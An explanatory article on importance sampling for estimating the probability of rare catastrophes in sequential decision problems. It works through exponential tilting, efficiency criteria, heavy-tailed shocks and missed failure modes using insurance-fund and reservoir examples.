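# Importance sampling for rare catastrophes in sequential decision problems, and why it needs to know which way to tilt

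## Why simulation misses rare catastrophes and how reweighting corrects for it

Importance sampling is a simulation method for estimating the probability of an event too rare for ordinary simulation to find. The analyst changes the probabilities inside the simulator so that the event happens often, then multiplies each simulated result by a factor that corrects for the change on average. Physicists used forerunners of the method in the late 1940s to calculate how particles pass through matter. *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2021) lists queues, communication networks, insurance and financial risk among the established uses of rare-event simulation, and the assessment of autonomous vehicles and assistive robots before release among the recent ones.

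### Trajectories and the catastrophic event

In a sequential decision problem, a person or controller acts repeatedly while chance changes the situation. For example, consider a small insurance fund that pays a monthly dividend. Its *state* is the money in its reserve at the start of each month, and its *action* is the dividend it pays that month. Its *policy*, the rule that determines the action from the state, is to pay out whatever is left of the month's premiums and never pay dividends from the reserve. The *disturbance* is the random input, here a large claim that arrives each month with probability 0.1, independently of other months. The reserve covers five large claims, and the fund does not refill it during the six months under study. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states, actions and disturbances in one complete simulated run.

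The *catastrophic event* is the set of trajectories that count as failure, and p is the probability that a trajectory falls in that set. The fund fails only if a large claim arrives in each of the six months, so p = 0.1⁶ = 10⁻⁶. We can calculate p here without simulation, so the fund is a convenient check on methods meant for systems where we can't.

The same ingredients describe a car or a robot. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) models a system that acts on imperfect observations of its state. Disturbances can enter through the sensors, the system's own choices or the environment's response. A function assigns each trajectory a number, and the trajectory is a failure if that number reaches a threshold. The distribution of the disturbances typically comes from real-world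 data or expert knowledge. An error in that distribution causes an error in p that no sampling method can remove.

The probability p is specific to one fixed policy. If the fund held back part of its dividends, the reserve would follow different paths and p would change. In *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events*, Frank, Mannor and Precup (2008) therefore separate policy evaluation from control, the search for the best policy. Training a policy on oversampled catastrophes is a further problem with its own difficulties. Falsification, also a different problem, looks for individual failures, often the most likely one, and can stop at a single kind of failure without establishing the overall probability of failure.

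### What crude Monte Carlo costs

Crude Monte Carlo means simulating with the true probabilities and counting how often the event occurs. Each run yields 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, which gives a variance of p(1 − p) per run and p(1 − p)/n for the average of n independent runs. The *relative error* is the standard deviation of the estimate divided by the true value:

relative error = √((1 − p)/(np)) ≈ 1/√(np) for small p.

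The error has to be relative because absolute error is uninformative for probabilities this small. An estimate of zero for the fund would be useless, even though its absolute error is only one in a million.

A relative error of 10% requires n ≈ 100/p runs, or 10⁸ when p = 10⁻⁶. At one second per run, that takes about three years. In *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation*, Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022) do the same calculation for p = 10⁻⁹, a level they consider possible in safety-critical work, and get 10¹¹ runs. The expected number of failures in n runs is np, so 10% relative error requires about 100 observed failures, however rare failures are.

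With only 100,000 runs of the fund, there is about a 90% chance of seeing no failures, which makes the estimate zero. If any failures occur, there is most likely exactly one, and the estimate is then 10⁻⁵, ten times too high. Even with enough runs to bring the relative error down to 10%, the estimate will miss by more than 10% about a third of the time, because the relative error is only one standard deviation. Bai and colleagues use Chebyshev's inequality, which bounds the chance of a large deviation by the variance, to find a number of runs that is guaranteed to be enough. For an estimate within 10% of p with 95% probability, their formula gives about 2 × 10⁹ runs at p = 10⁻⁶. The bound is loose, and the usual normal approximation gives about 4 × 10⁸, which is still far too many for a slow simulator.

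### Sampling from another distribution and reweighting

Let P(τ) be the probability, or the density, of a trajectory τ under the true process, and let I(τ) equal 1 if τ is a failure and 0 if it is not. A *proposal* Q is the altered distribution from which the analyst draws trajectories instead. Multiplying and dividing by Q(τ) leaves the sum for p unchanged:

p = Σ I(τ) P(τ) = Σ I(τ) (P(τ)/Q(τ)) Q(τ) = E_Q( I(τ) w(τ) ), with w(τ) = P(τ)/Q(τ).

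For continuous disturbances an integral replaces the sum. The ratio w(τ) is the *importance weight*, which much of the literature calls the likelihood ratio. The last expression is an average over trajectories from Q, so a simulation under Q can estimate it:

estimate of p = (1/n) × the sum of I(τᵢ) w(τᵢ) over n trajectories drawn from Q.

Every term in the sum has expectation p by the identity above, so the estimator is unbiased, meaning that it averages to p over many repetitions of the whole study. If the proposal makes some failure a thousand times more frequent, each occurrence of that failure gets a weight of 1/1000.

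If the simulator gives the fund a large claim each month with probability 0.9 instead of 0.1, six claims in a row occur in 0.9⁶ ≈ 53% of runs. Each of those runs has weight (0.1/0.9)⁶ ≈ 1.88 × 10⁻⁶, and every other run contributes zero. The product of frequency and weight is 10⁻⁶, which is the true probability. The relative error of a single run is 0.94, so about 90 runs give 10% accuracy, compared with a hundred million for crude Monte Carlo.

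One might expect the weight to be out of reach for a realistic system. The probability of a trajectory includes the simulator's own transition probabilities, and as Corso and colleagues point out, the analyst can often sample from these but cannot evaluate them. What saves the method is that the proposal need not touch them. Let d(u|x) be the true distribution of a disturbance u in state x, and q(u|x) the altered one. If only the disturbances change, the starting distribution, the policy's choices and the transitions appear identically in P(τ) and Q(τ) and cancel, which leaves one ratio per step:

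w(τ) = the product over t = 1, …, T of d(uₜ|xₜ)/q(uₜ|xₜ).

In the fund's case, a month with a large claim contributes a factor of 1/9 and a month without one contributes a factor of 9. Frank and colleagues use ratios of the same form for a simulator in which the analyst can change only the frequency of the rare event. The change can also vary between states, because q(u|x) depends on the state, so a proposal can change the probabilities a lot in some states and leave them alone in others. A systematic change that makes some outcomes more likely is called a *tilt*. A standard method is exponential tilting, which multiplies probabilities by exp(θx) and renormalises.

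Because each weight is a product, the fund's weights range from 1/531,441 to 531,441 over only six months. The large weights do no harm here because they belong to runs without claims, which contribute zero whatever their weight. But when failures differ greatly in weight, a few runs dominate the average, and a longer trajectory has more factors through which such differences can build up. Delecki and colleagues say the variance grows roughly exponentially with the dimension of the problem, though a well-designed proposal can reduce it.

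The identity holds if the proposal can produce every failure that the true process can, meaning that Q(τ) is positive for every failure τ with P(τ) positive. This is called the *support condition*. If it is violated, the estimate converges to a value that is too low by the total probability, under P, of the failures the proposal cannot produce. The proposal does not have to produce safe trajectories. A proposal can satisfy the condition and still be of little use in practice. For example, if it produces an important failure only once in 10¹² runs, an analyst with 10⁴ runs will almost certainly never see that failure.

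### The proposal that would need only one run

Among all proposals one has no error at all. The *zero-variance distribution* is the true distribution conditioned on the catastrophic event, so it contains failures only, in the proportions in which they really occur:

Q₀(τ) = I(τ) P(τ)/p,

so that w(τ) = P(τ)/Q₀(τ) = p for every failure τ.

Every trajectory from Q₀ is a failure with weight p, so a single run gives p exactly, as *Variational approach to rare event simulation using least-squares regression* (2019) notes. For the fund, a large claim is certain to arrive every month under Q₀, and each run has weight 10⁻⁶.

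Writing down Q₀ requires knowing its denominator, p, which is the probability the simulation is meant to estimate. Blanchet and Lam (2011), in *Rare Event Simulation Techniques*, note that access to this distribution would make simulation unnecessary, but that a good proposal should resemble the true process as it behaves on the way to failure, which asymptotic theory can often describe approximately. For a process that moves from state to state, L’Ecuyer, Blanchet and colleagues, in *Asymptotic Robustness of Estimators in Rare-Event Simulation*, show that the ideal proposal multiplies the probability of each transition from x to y by h(y)/h(x), where the *hitting probability* h(x) is the chance that the catastrophe will still occur from state x. In practice h is unknown, but even an approximation to it can greatly improve accuracy.

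How much a departure from the ideal costs follows from the second moment of a single term. Under Q, the expectation of I(τ)w(τ)² equals the expectation of I(τ)w(τ) under P, because one factor of w converts the one average into the other. Subtracting p² and dividing by p² gives

(relative error of one run)² = (average weight of a true failure)/p − 1,

where the average runs over failures in their natural proportions. With the zero-variance distribution the average weight is p and the error vanishes. With the fund's 0.9 it is 1.88 × 10⁻⁶, which gives 0.88, the square of the 0.94 above. Now suppose that one common kind of failure is almost absent from the proposal. Its weight P(τ)/Q(τ) is enormous, it enters the average in proportion to how often it truly happens, and the relative error grows accordingly. Producing plenty of failures of some other kind does not bring it down.

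### When a proposal counts as efficient

Theorists judge proposals on a family of problems in which the event becomes increasingly rare, for example as an insurer's starting capital grows. An estimator has *bounded relative error* if the relative error of a single run stays below a fixed ceiling as p goes to zero. The same number of runs is then enough however rare the event becomes. *Path-ZVA* (2018), which studies highly reliable Markov systems, also considers vanishing relative error, a stronger property in which the relative error of a single run goes to zero.

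*Asymptotic efficiency*, also called logarithmic efficiency, is a weaker requirement. The number of runs needed may grow as p falls, but more slowly than any power of 1/p. This means the ratio of the logarithm of the second moment to log p must tend to 2. No ratio above 2 is possible, because an unbiased estimator's second moment is always at least p² (Choi and Glynn, 2025, *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations*). Crude Monte Carlo has second moment p, so its ratio is only 1.

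The fund shows that an estimator can fail these strict standards and still be good enough for the problem at hand. If the fund faces k months with a reserve for k − 1 large claims, then p = 10⁻ᵏ. A proposal that keeps the claim probability at 0.9 scores about 1.95, so it is not asymptotically efficient. Yet at k = 60, where p = 10⁻⁶⁰, it needs only about 56,000 runs for 10% accuracy. Raising the claim probability with the horizon, to 1 − 1/k, gives bounded relative error, and 200 runs are then enough for every k from 6 upwards. L’Ecuyer and colleagues report that the best available estimators in queueing and finance often reach only logarithmic efficiency. They add that the definitions ignore the computing time of each run, and that practitioners usually correct for this by multiplying the variance by the expected time. Choi and Glynn note that for many applications no efficiency proof is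 available.

### Which failures to make common

Almost any proposal gives an unbiased estimator, which is the method's weak point. Suppose an analyst tilts the fund the wrong way and lowers the claim probability to 0.01. The estimator is still unbiased, but the fatal sequence now appears about once in 10¹² runs, with a weight of a million, so any study of practical size will almost certainly return zero. A zero at least looks suspicious. Choi and Glynn describe a worse case, in which the sampler produces many failures with moderate weights and the sample variance looks acceptable, but the most probable part of the event has not yet been sampled. The estimate can then be far too low without any sign of it in the sample.

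The task is therefore to change the probabilities so that simulations often fail in the ways the true process would. For the fund, the obvious direction was toward more claims. The direction is less obvious for the inverted pendulum that Delecki and colleagues test, a rod that a controller must keep upright against random torques and that can fall to either side. All 200 of the crude Monte Carlo trajectories they plot are safe. The proposal that finds falls on both sides adds torque in whichever direction the rod already leans, so the direction of the added torque depends on the state.

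## Choosing what to tilt and by how much when the direction is known

Consider a reservoir whose water level, measured from normal, starts at zero and changes by a random shock in each of 16 steps. The shocks are independent, and each has the standard normal distribution N(0,1). The operator's policy is to do nothing. A trajectory ends in catastrophe if its final level, which is the sum S of its shocks, is at least 16. S has a standard deviation of 4, so the probability of catastrophe is p = Φ(−4) ≈ 3.17 × 10⁻⁵, where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. Crude Monte Carlo needs about 3.2 million runs to estimate p with a relative error of 10%.

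The direction here is obvious, since only upward shocks raise the level. The analyst still has to decide which of the simulator's probabilities to change and by how much.

### What an analyst can tilt

The disturbances are usually the easiest thing to tilt, because everything else then cancels from the importance weight. The analyst only needs to be able to feed disturbances into the simulator and know their true distribution.

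If explicit probabilities or rates govern each move between states, the analyst can change those instead, but this requires access to the inside of the model. A standard example is a queue with two stations, where the event is a very large total number of customers. The usual tilt swaps the arrival rate with the second station's service rate, so that customers arrive faster than that station can serve them. *When Machine Learning Meets Importance Sampling* (2025) cites a proof by De Boer that no other fixed choice of rates can be asymptotically efficient. For some values of the original rates, the swap is not asymptotically efficient either.

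To tilt the starting states, the analyst must know their distribution and be able to reset the simulator to any chosen state. This tilt adds a single ratio to the weight. It isn't possible when every trajectory starts in the same state, as in the reservoir.

If the policy chooses its actions at random, the analyst has a fourth option, which is to make the dangerous actions more frequent. Each action then contributes a ratio to the weight, and the result is still an estimate of p for the original policy. The analyst must know the policy's action probabilities and be able to override its choices. This does not work with a deterministic policy, because any run with a different action has a true probability of zero and therefore a weight of zero.

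### Exponential tilting

Exponential tilting changes the distribution of a disturbance X through a single number θ. Its normalising constant comes from the *cumulant function*

ψ(θ) = log E(exp(θX)),

where the expectation is under the true distribution. If d(x) is the true density, the tilted density is

q(x) = d(x) exp(θx − ψ(θ)).

A positive θ makes large values more likely, and subtracting ψ(θ) makes the new density integrate to one. The tilted distribution has mean ψ′(θ). For a standard normal shock, ψ(θ) = θ²/2 and the tilted distribution is N(θ,1), so tilting shifts the mean by θ. For a claim that either arrives or doesn't, tilting changes the arrival probability. The insurance fund's change from 0.1 to 0.9 was a tilt with θ = log 81 ≈ 4.4.

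When the same tilt applies to n independent shocks, the ratios d(x)/q(x) multiply to

w = exp(−θS + nψ(θ)).

The weight depends on the individual shocks only through their sum, so all trajectories with the same sum have the same weight. *Efficient large deviation estimation based on importance sampling* (Guyader and Touchette, 2021) identifies this as the property that makes exponential tilting efficient. The paper also constructs efficient proposals without this property, whose weights vary within limits among trajectories with the same sum.

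### Putting the mean at the threshold

The best θ follows from a bound on the weights. Suppose failure means S ≥ na, an average shock of at least a. For positive θ, every failure then has a weight of at most exp(−n(θa − ψ(θ))), and the second moment of a single term is at most the square of that. The bound is tightest where θa − ψ(θ) is largest, which is where its derivative is zero:

ψ′(θ) = a.

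The left side is the mean of a tilted shock, so the rule is to tilt until the average shock equals the threshold. Let I(a) be the largest value of θa − ψ(θ). Large-deviations theory, which studies how fast such probabilities shrink, shows that p falls roughly as exp(−nI(a)). The second moment therefore falls at least as fast as p², apart from factors that grow more slowly than exponentially, and the tilt is asymptotically efficient. *On Monte Carlo Estimation of Large Deviations Probabilities* (Sadowsky, 1996) unified and generalised several earlier optimality results of this kind.

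The tilt also approximates the zero-variance distribution. Choi and Glynn explain that, for large n, the shocks in a failed trajectory look like draws from an exponentially tilted version of the true distribution. In the reservoir, failed trajectories under the true process end at an average level of 16.9, or 16 slightly bad shocks of about 1.06 each.

For the reservoir a = 1, so the rule gives θ = 1 and each shock comes from N(1,1). About half the runs now fail, with weights of exp(8 − S). The identity from the previous section gives the second moment, and with it the cost:

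E_Q(I w²) = E_P(I w) = the average of exp(8 − S) over S ~ N(0,16), counting only S ≥ 16.

Multiplying the N(0,16) density by exp(−S) and completing the square turns it into e⁸ times the density of N(−16,16). The average is therefore e⁸ · e⁸ times the probability that a variable with mean −16 and standard deviation 4 reaches 16. That is eight standard deviations, so

relative second moment = e¹⁶ Φ(−8)/p² ≈ 5.5.

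Subtracting 1 gives 4.5 for the squared relative error of one run, and dividing by 0.1² gives about 450 runs. Crude Monte Carlo needs 7,000 times as many.

The remaining error comes mostly from overshoot, because failures under the tilt end at 19.2 on average, well above the true average of 16.9. The effect of overshoot grows slowly with n. With 64 shocks and a threshold of 64, p is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ and the same rule needs about 930 runs. This fits a result that Guyader and Touchette cite, that the required number of runs grows only as √n in some cases.

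The gain is smaller for mildly rare events. Carney, Kantz and Nicol (2020), in *Analysis and Simulation of Extremes and Rare Events in Complex Systems*, tilt a single standard normal variable to estimate the chance that it exceeds 2, which is about 2%. The best shift is again close to the threshold, and it reduces the relative error by a factor of roughly 4. Crude sampling would need about 16 times as many runs to achieve the same reduction.

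### Dividing the tilt among several inputs

The same θ should apply to every input in the sum, but inputs with more variance shift further, because the mean of a normal input with variance σ² moves by θσ². Suppose the reservoir's starting level were also random, with variance 4. The total variance would be 20 and the rule would give θ = 0.8. The mean starting level would then rise by 3.2 and the mean of each shock by 0.8, which together would put the average final level at 16.

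Dividing the shift unevenly can greatly increase the number of runs needed. If the analyst shifts eight of the original 16 shocks by 2 and leaves the other eight alone, the average final level is still 16 and half the runs still fail. But the relative second moment becomes e³²Φ(−8)/p², and 10% accuracy needs about 4.9 billion runs, far more than crude Monte Carlo needs. In real failures, the rise is spread over all 16 shocks. This proposal rarely produces such trajectories, so they get very large weights when they occur.

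The same calculation shows how many more runs the analyst needs when access to the simulator is limited. If the analyst can control only eight of the shocks, the best common shift for them is about 0.7, which leaves the average final level at only 5.6. The estimate then takes about 170,000 runs, almost 400 times as many as when every shock is tilted, though still only about a nineteenth as many as crude simulation.

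### Tilting too little or too much

For any common shift θ, the derivation above gives a relative second moment of e^(16θ²) Φ(−4(1 + θ))/p².

| Shift of each shock | Share of runs that fail | Relative second moment | Runs for 10% relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (crude Monte Carlo) | 0.003% | 32,000 | 3.2 million |
| 0.25 | 0.13% | 777 | 78,000 |
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 54 | 5,300 |
| 1 | 50% | 5.5 | 450 |
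| 1.5 | 97.7% | 33 | 3,200 |
| 2 | 99.997% | 11,000 | 1.1 million |

The optimal shift is about 1.03, but using it saves only about 1% of the runs, so there is no need to find it. A shift half a unit too large multiplies the number of runs needed by about 7, and one half a unit too small multiplies it by about 12, which is still feasible in many studies. Beyond a shift of about 2.07, the tilted estimator is worse than crude Monte Carlo even though practically every run fails, so a high failure rate is not evidence of a good tilt. *A unified perspective on exponential tilt and bridge algorithms for rare trajectories* (2023) warns more generally that a badly chosen θ can increase the variability substantially.

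The variance doesn't tell the analyst what a study with too few runs will look like. Choi and Glynn work this out by letting the number of runs grow exponentially with n, the number of shocks. The quantity that matters is

I^θ(a) = I(a) − θa + ψ(θ),

the rate at which the chance of an average shock near a shrinks under the tilted distribution. For normal shocks it equals (a − θ)²/2. The estimate becomes reliable once the number of runs exceeds about exp(n I^θ(a)), whether the tilt is too weak or too strong. This is a statement about exponents and leaves out slower-growing factors, which can matter a lot at n = 16.

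If the tilt is too weak and there are too few runs, the analyst will almost certainly see no failures and estimate the failure probability p as zero. If the tilt is too strong, failures appear from the start, but most of them are far beyond the failure threshold. The estimator then effectively measures the probability of only the severe failures that the runs can reach, so it underestimates p until there are enough runs to include failures near the threshold.

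Choi and Glynn checked this with standard normal shocks and a threshold of 0.8 for their average. For each tilt they tried, the estimates began to settle after about the predicted number of runs. With fewer runs, crude simulation and weak tilts at first gave estimates of zero, while strong tilts gave positive estimates that were too low.

In the reservoir, a shift of 2 brings the typical final level to 32. Two-thirds of real failures end between 16 and 17, but only about one tilted run in 18,000 ends there. An analyst who stops after 1,000 runs will typically get an estimate of around 2 × 10⁻⁶, more than ten times too low. The standard error from the same runs does not reveal the error, because it can never exceed the estimate when all the terms are zero or positive. If the size of the tilt is uncertain, a smaller tilt is safer, because it is easy to notice when too few runs fail.

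A proposal with the right mean can also fail if its shape is wrong. In a second experiment, Choi and Glynn used exponentially distributed shocks with mean 1 and estimated the probability that their average exceeds 1.3. They compared the correct tilt, an exponential distribution with mean 1.3, with a normal distribution with mean 1.3 and variance 1. With the same number of runs, the normal proposal gave much lower estimates. About 10% of the shocks it generates are negative, which is impossible under the true distribution, so every run containing one has weight zero.

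### When failure can come at any time

The rule of putting the mean at the threshold depends on the reservoir having a deadline, and many systems have none. Siegmund's 1976 result, the origin of efficient exponential tilting for rare events, covers systems without a deadline. *Rare event simulation for Markov modulated walks* credits him with the first logarithmically efficient algorithm for independent light-tailed steps, meaning steps whose large values become rare at least exponentially fast.

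Siegmund (1976), in *Importance Sampling in the Monte Carlo Study of Sequential Tests*, considers a statistical test that adds up evidence one observation at a time and stops when the total leaves an interval. The rare event is an exit at the upper end, b, when the average step is negative. Since the stopping time T is random, the weight exp(−θS_T + Tψ(θ)) depends on T as well as on S_T, the total at stopping. Siegmund chooses the positive θ for which ψ(θ) = 0. The T term then vanishes, and every run that exits at b has a weight of at most exp(−θb).

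Suppose the reservoir drains slightly, so that each step has mean −0.5 and variance 1, and failure means ever reaching a level of 10. Then ψ(θ) = −θ/2 + θ²/2, which is zero at θ = 1. Tilting by this θ reverses the drift, giving the steps a mean of +0.5. *Importance sampling for maxima on trees* (2020) points out that, for walks of this kind, the tilted process is certain to reach the threshold. Reaching it takes about 20 steps here, and the weight is exp(−S_T), which is at most 4.5 × 10⁻⁵. Under the true distribution the level might never reach 10, so a crude simulation would have no natural point at which to stop.

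*Efficient importance sampling for Monte Carlo evaluation of exceedance probabilities* restates that, for any other θ, the second moment becomes exponentially larger than under Siegmund's choice as the threshold rises. For this event, a different positive drift would also make every run fail, but the weights would again depend on the random time T.

### Heavy-tailed shocks

All of this assumes that ψ(θ) is finite for some positive θ. Insurance claims, service times and financial losses often have heavy tails, where the probability of exceeding x falls only as a power of x. The factor exp(θx) grows faster than any power, so E(exp(θX)) is infinite for every positive θ (Murthy, Juneja and Blanchet, 2013, *Optimal Rare Event Monte Carlo for Markov Modulated Regularly Varying Random Walks*). The exponential tilt then does not exist, because it has no finite normalising constant.

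When shocks are heavy-tailed, a large sum usually comes from a single enormous shock, rather than from many slightly bad ones as it does with normal shocks. Shifting every heavy-tailed shock up a little would therefore produce many failures of a kind that hardly ever happens. The proposal has to make one enormous shock likely and leave the others unchanged.

Murthy and colleagues do this by splitting the failure event in two. Suppose each of the reservoir's 16 shocks has mean zero but a heavy upper tail, with a probability of 10⁻⁶ of exceeding 100, and the reservoir fails if their sum exceeds 100. The first part contains the failures in which at least one shock exceeds 100. Each run picks one of the 16 steps at random, draws its shock from the true distribution conditioned on exceeding 100, and draws the other 15 as usual. If the sum exceeds 100, the run contributes 16 × 10⁻⁶ divided by the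 number of shocks above 100. Otherwise it contributes zero. The number of shocks above 100 is nearly always one, so almost every failure contributes the same amount and the variance is small.

The second part covers failures in which no single shock exceeds 100. Cutting the distribution off at 100 makes E(exp(θX)) finite, so exponential tilting works again, and Murthy and colleagues' formula gives θ ≈ 0.11. Adding the estimates for the two parts gives the estimate of p. They prove that its relative error goes to zero as the number of steps grows, provided the threshold grows fast enough with it. Their proof also covers shocks whose distribution depends on a background Markov chain, such as changing economic conditions. With light tails, the standard method also tilts the chain's transitions towards the dangerous conditions, but they show that tilting the shocks is enough for heavy tails.

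Some failures need more than one enormous shock. Wang and Rhee (2023), in *Importance Sampling Strategy for Heavy-Tailed Systems with Catastrophe Principle*, first work out the smallest number of large jumps that can cause the event. They then simulate the true process with a fixed probability v, and otherwise simulate the process conditioned on at least that many large jumps. Because the true process is part of this mixture, no weight can exceed 1/v. The estimator has bounded relative error if the cutoff for a "large" jump is low enough that failures with fewer such jumps have probability much smaller than p².

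In a queue with three servers, for example, suppose each server completes one job per hour on average, jobs arrive at 2.5 per hour, and failure means that the queue grows by more than one job per hour over a long period. One enormous job blocks one server and leaves two working, so the queue grows by only 0.5 jobs per hour. Two enormous jobs leave one server working, so the queue grows by 1.5 jobs per hour and the system fails. The proposal therefore needs to make two enormous jobs likely, not just one.

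If jumps can occur in several places, the analyst must compare their probabilities as well as count them. Wang and Rhee describe a network in which two stations pass most of their work on to a third, and failure is a large backlog at the third. One enormous job arriving directly at the third station can cause failure. So can two enormous jobs, one at each of the other stations, though either alone would make the backlog grow too slowly. In their example, the pair is the more likely cause, even though it takes two rare arrivals, because job sizes have much heavier tails at the first two stations than at the third.

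## What goes wrong when the direction is wrong or incomplete

In the reservoir example, the right direction to push was easy to see. In a larger simulator, the analyst may push an input the wrong way, push inputs that don't affect the failure, or push correctly towards one *failure mode* (one distinct way the catastrophe can happen) but overlook another. The same 16 shocks illustrate the effect of each mistake.

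### A shift with the wrong sign

Suppose a sign error shifts each shock by −0.25, when the best shift is about +1. The formula from the previous section, e^(16θ²)Φ(−4(1 + θ))/p², gives a relative second moment of e·Φ(−3)/p² ≈ 3.7 million. This is 116 times the figure for crude Monte Carlo, so 10% accuracy takes about 370 million runs instead of 3.2 million.

Nobody would run that many, so consider a study of 10,000 runs. The final level now averages −4, five standard deviations from the failure threshold, so each run fails with probability 2.9 × 10⁻⁷. In 99.7% of such studies, no run fails. The estimate and its reported error are then both zero, because every run contributes a zero.

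Nearly all of the other 0.3% of studies contain a single failure. Its weight averages about 110, which makes the estimate about 350 times too high. These rare overestimates balance the many zeros (0.29% of 350 is about 1), so the estimator is unbiased, with an average of exactly p over all studies. But an analyst who runs one study will almost certainly get an estimate of zero.

With the full-sized tilt in the wrong direction, a shift of −1, a failure appears once in 1.6 × 10¹⁵ runs.

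### Shifting inputs that don't matter

Suppose the simulator also draws 100 standard normal shocks that have no effect on the reservoir, such as demand for water in a district it doesn't supply. An analyst who is unsure which inputs matter shifts the 16 relevant shocks by 1 and the other 100 by 0.3. The runs fail as often as before, but each weight is now a product of 100 more likelihood ratios.

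Shifting one standard normal input by δ gives a ratio whose mean square under the proposal is exp(δ²). For 100 independent inputs, the second moment is therefore multiplied by

exp(100 × 0.3²) = e⁹ ≈ 8,100.

The relative second moment rises from 5.5 to about 45,000, so a relative error of 10% takes about 4.5 million runs, more than crude Monte Carlo needs.

In a small study the estimate will usually be too low. The product of the 100 irrelevant ratios averages 1, but its typical value is e^(−4.5) ≈ 0.011. Half of the average comes from the roughly one run in 740 whose product exceeds 90. Suppose the analyst does 450 runs, which would have been enough without the extra shifts. About 225 of them fail, and in roughly three out of four such studies, none of the failures has a product above 90. The estimates from the studies with no such failure average half the true value.

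The penalty depends on the sum of the squared shifts, so many small shifts can increase it as much as a few large ones. Shifting 1,000 irrelevant inputs by 0.1 each multiplies the second moment by 22,000. An input can also become irrelevant partway through a run. If failure means ever reaching a certain level, disturbances after the run first reaches that level don't affect the outcome, so the analyst should stop tilting at that point.

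### A missed failure mode

If the reservoir can fail in drought as well as in flood, the catastrophe is a final level of at least 16 or at most −16. By symmetry, its probability is 2p ≈ 6.33 × 10⁻⁵. An analyst who considers only floods shifts every shock by +1.

About half the runs end in flood, with the same moderate weights as before, and the estimate settles near 3.17 × 10⁻⁵, half the true value. With 10,000 runs the reported standard error is about 2% of the estimate, so the true value is 47 standard errors away. More runs shrink the reported error but don't bring the estimate closer to the true value.

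Under this proposal the final level averages +16, so a drought is eight standard deviations below the mean and occurs once in 1.6 × 10¹⁵ runs. To find what droughts add to the second moment, average the weight exp(8 − S) over the true distribution of S, counting only S ≤ −16. Completing the square as before gives

e¹⁶ Φ(0) = ½e¹⁶ ≈ 4.4 million.

Dividing by (2p)² gives a relative second moment of about 10¹⁵, so 10% accuracy would take about 10¹⁷ runs.

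If one of a study's 10,000 runs ended in drought, that run would have a weight of around 50 billion and would raise the estimated probability to about five million, which is absurd. This happens in one study in 160 billion. The other studies estimate half the true probability, and the average over all studies is exactly the true value, 2p.

### When the recommended tilt makes things worse

Large-deviations theory identifies the most probable way for a rare event to happen, and the usual advice was to tilt towards it. *Counterexamples in importance sampling for large deviations probabilities* (Glasserman and Wang, 1997) gives examples where this advice provably fails. In some, the variance falls more slowly than that of crude Monte Carlo as the event becomes rarer. In others it grows, and it can even be infinite. In all the examples, the rare event can happen in more than one way.

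One of them is a sum S of n independent shocks, where the event is |S| ≥ na. If the shocks have a positive mean, the upper threshold is usually the easier one to reach, so the standard tilt is upward, with ψ′(θ) = a. The lower failures then add this to the second moment:

exp(nψ(θ)) × the average of exp(−θS) over the true process, counting only S ≤ −na.

Very negative sums are rare, but their weights grow exponentially. Which effect wins depends on the distribution of the shocks and on a.

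For normal shocks with mean 1 and variance 1, the upward tilt is θ = a − 1. The factor exp(−θS) turns the true shocks into normal shocks with mean 2 − a, and the lower threshold is 2 below that mean. Up to slower-growing factors, the lower failures therefore contribute exp(n((a − 1)² − 2)) to the tilted estimator's second moment. The square of the true probability falls as exp(−n(a − 1)²), while the second moment of crude Monte Carlo falls as exp(−n(a − 1)²/2). Comparing the exponents gives four ranges of a.

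| Threshold a | One-sided upward tilt as n grows |
|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | Asymptotically efficient, despite ignoring the lower side |
| 2 to 2.15 | Not efficient, but its variance falls faster than that of crude Monte Carlo |
| 2.15 to 2.41 | Variance falls more slowly than that of crude Monte Carlo |
| Above 2.41 | Variance grows as the event becomes rarer |

The exact boundaries are 2, 1 + 2/√3 and 1 + √2. Raising the threshold makes the lower failures rarer, but it also requires a stronger upward tilt, which increases their weights faster.

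Bai and colleagues rerun an example from Glasserman and Wang in which each shock is a normal variable with mean 1.5 and variance 1, minus an exponential variable with mean 1. For a threshold of 1.5, the upward tilt is θ ≈ 0.62, and the formula above implies that the second moment grows by a factor of about 2.4 with each added shock. For a threshold of 2 or more, θ is at least 1 and the variance is infinite for any number of shocks, because the probability of a shock below −x falls only as exp(−x) while the weights grow as exp(θx).

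### Covering every known mode

Glasserman and Wang also give an efficient alternative for each of their examples that gives explicit weight to the less probable paths the standard analysis ignores. For the two-sided sum, the simplest repair is to estimate each side from its own tilted sample and add the results. In the reservoir example, 225 runs shifted up and 225 shifted down are enough for 10% accuracy.

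A *mixture proposal* does the same in a single sample. At the start of each run the simulator tosses a fair coin and shifts all 16 shocks by +1 or all 16 by −1. Let Q₊ and Q₋ be the two shifted distributions. The weight is

w(τ) = P(τ)/(½Q₊(τ) + ½Q₋(τ)) = e⁸/cosh(S).

Every flood or drought now has a moderate weight. The relative second moment falls from 10¹⁵ to about 5.5, so the estimate again needs about 450 runs.

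The simulator has to toss the coin once for the whole trajectory. If it tossed the coin separately for each shock, the upward and downward tilts would mostly cancel and only about 0.4% of runs would fail. The denominator of the weight must also be the density of the whole mixture. If the analyst divided by only the density of the component that produced the run, a rare drought from the upward component would still have its enormous weight.

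With the full mixture, a sample's weight is at most 1/α times its weight under any single component with share α. A failure therefore has a moderate weight as long as at least one component makes it common. For light-tailed problems of the standard type, Bai and colleagues prove that the mixture is asymptotically efficient if it contains one tilt, with any fixed positive share, for each *dominating point*. These points are locally most probable failures, chosen so that every other failure lies beyond at least one of them.

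*An information identity reveals the geometry of deviation events* (Balsubramani, 2026) compares a one-mode proposal with a mixture on an event with four modes. Each of n draws picks one of four letters with equal probability, and the event occurs when some letter makes up at least half the draws. The one-mode proposal picks the first letter with probability 1/2 and the others with probability 1/6 each. Each estimate uses 40,000 simulated samples.

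The one-mode estimate is a quarter of the exact probability from n = 40 onwards, even though the reported relative standard deviation of a single sample is about 2, which implies a standard error of only about 1%. The mixture of all four tilts stays within 2% of the exact value at every n tested, up to n = 160, where the probability is 4 × 10⁻¹¹.

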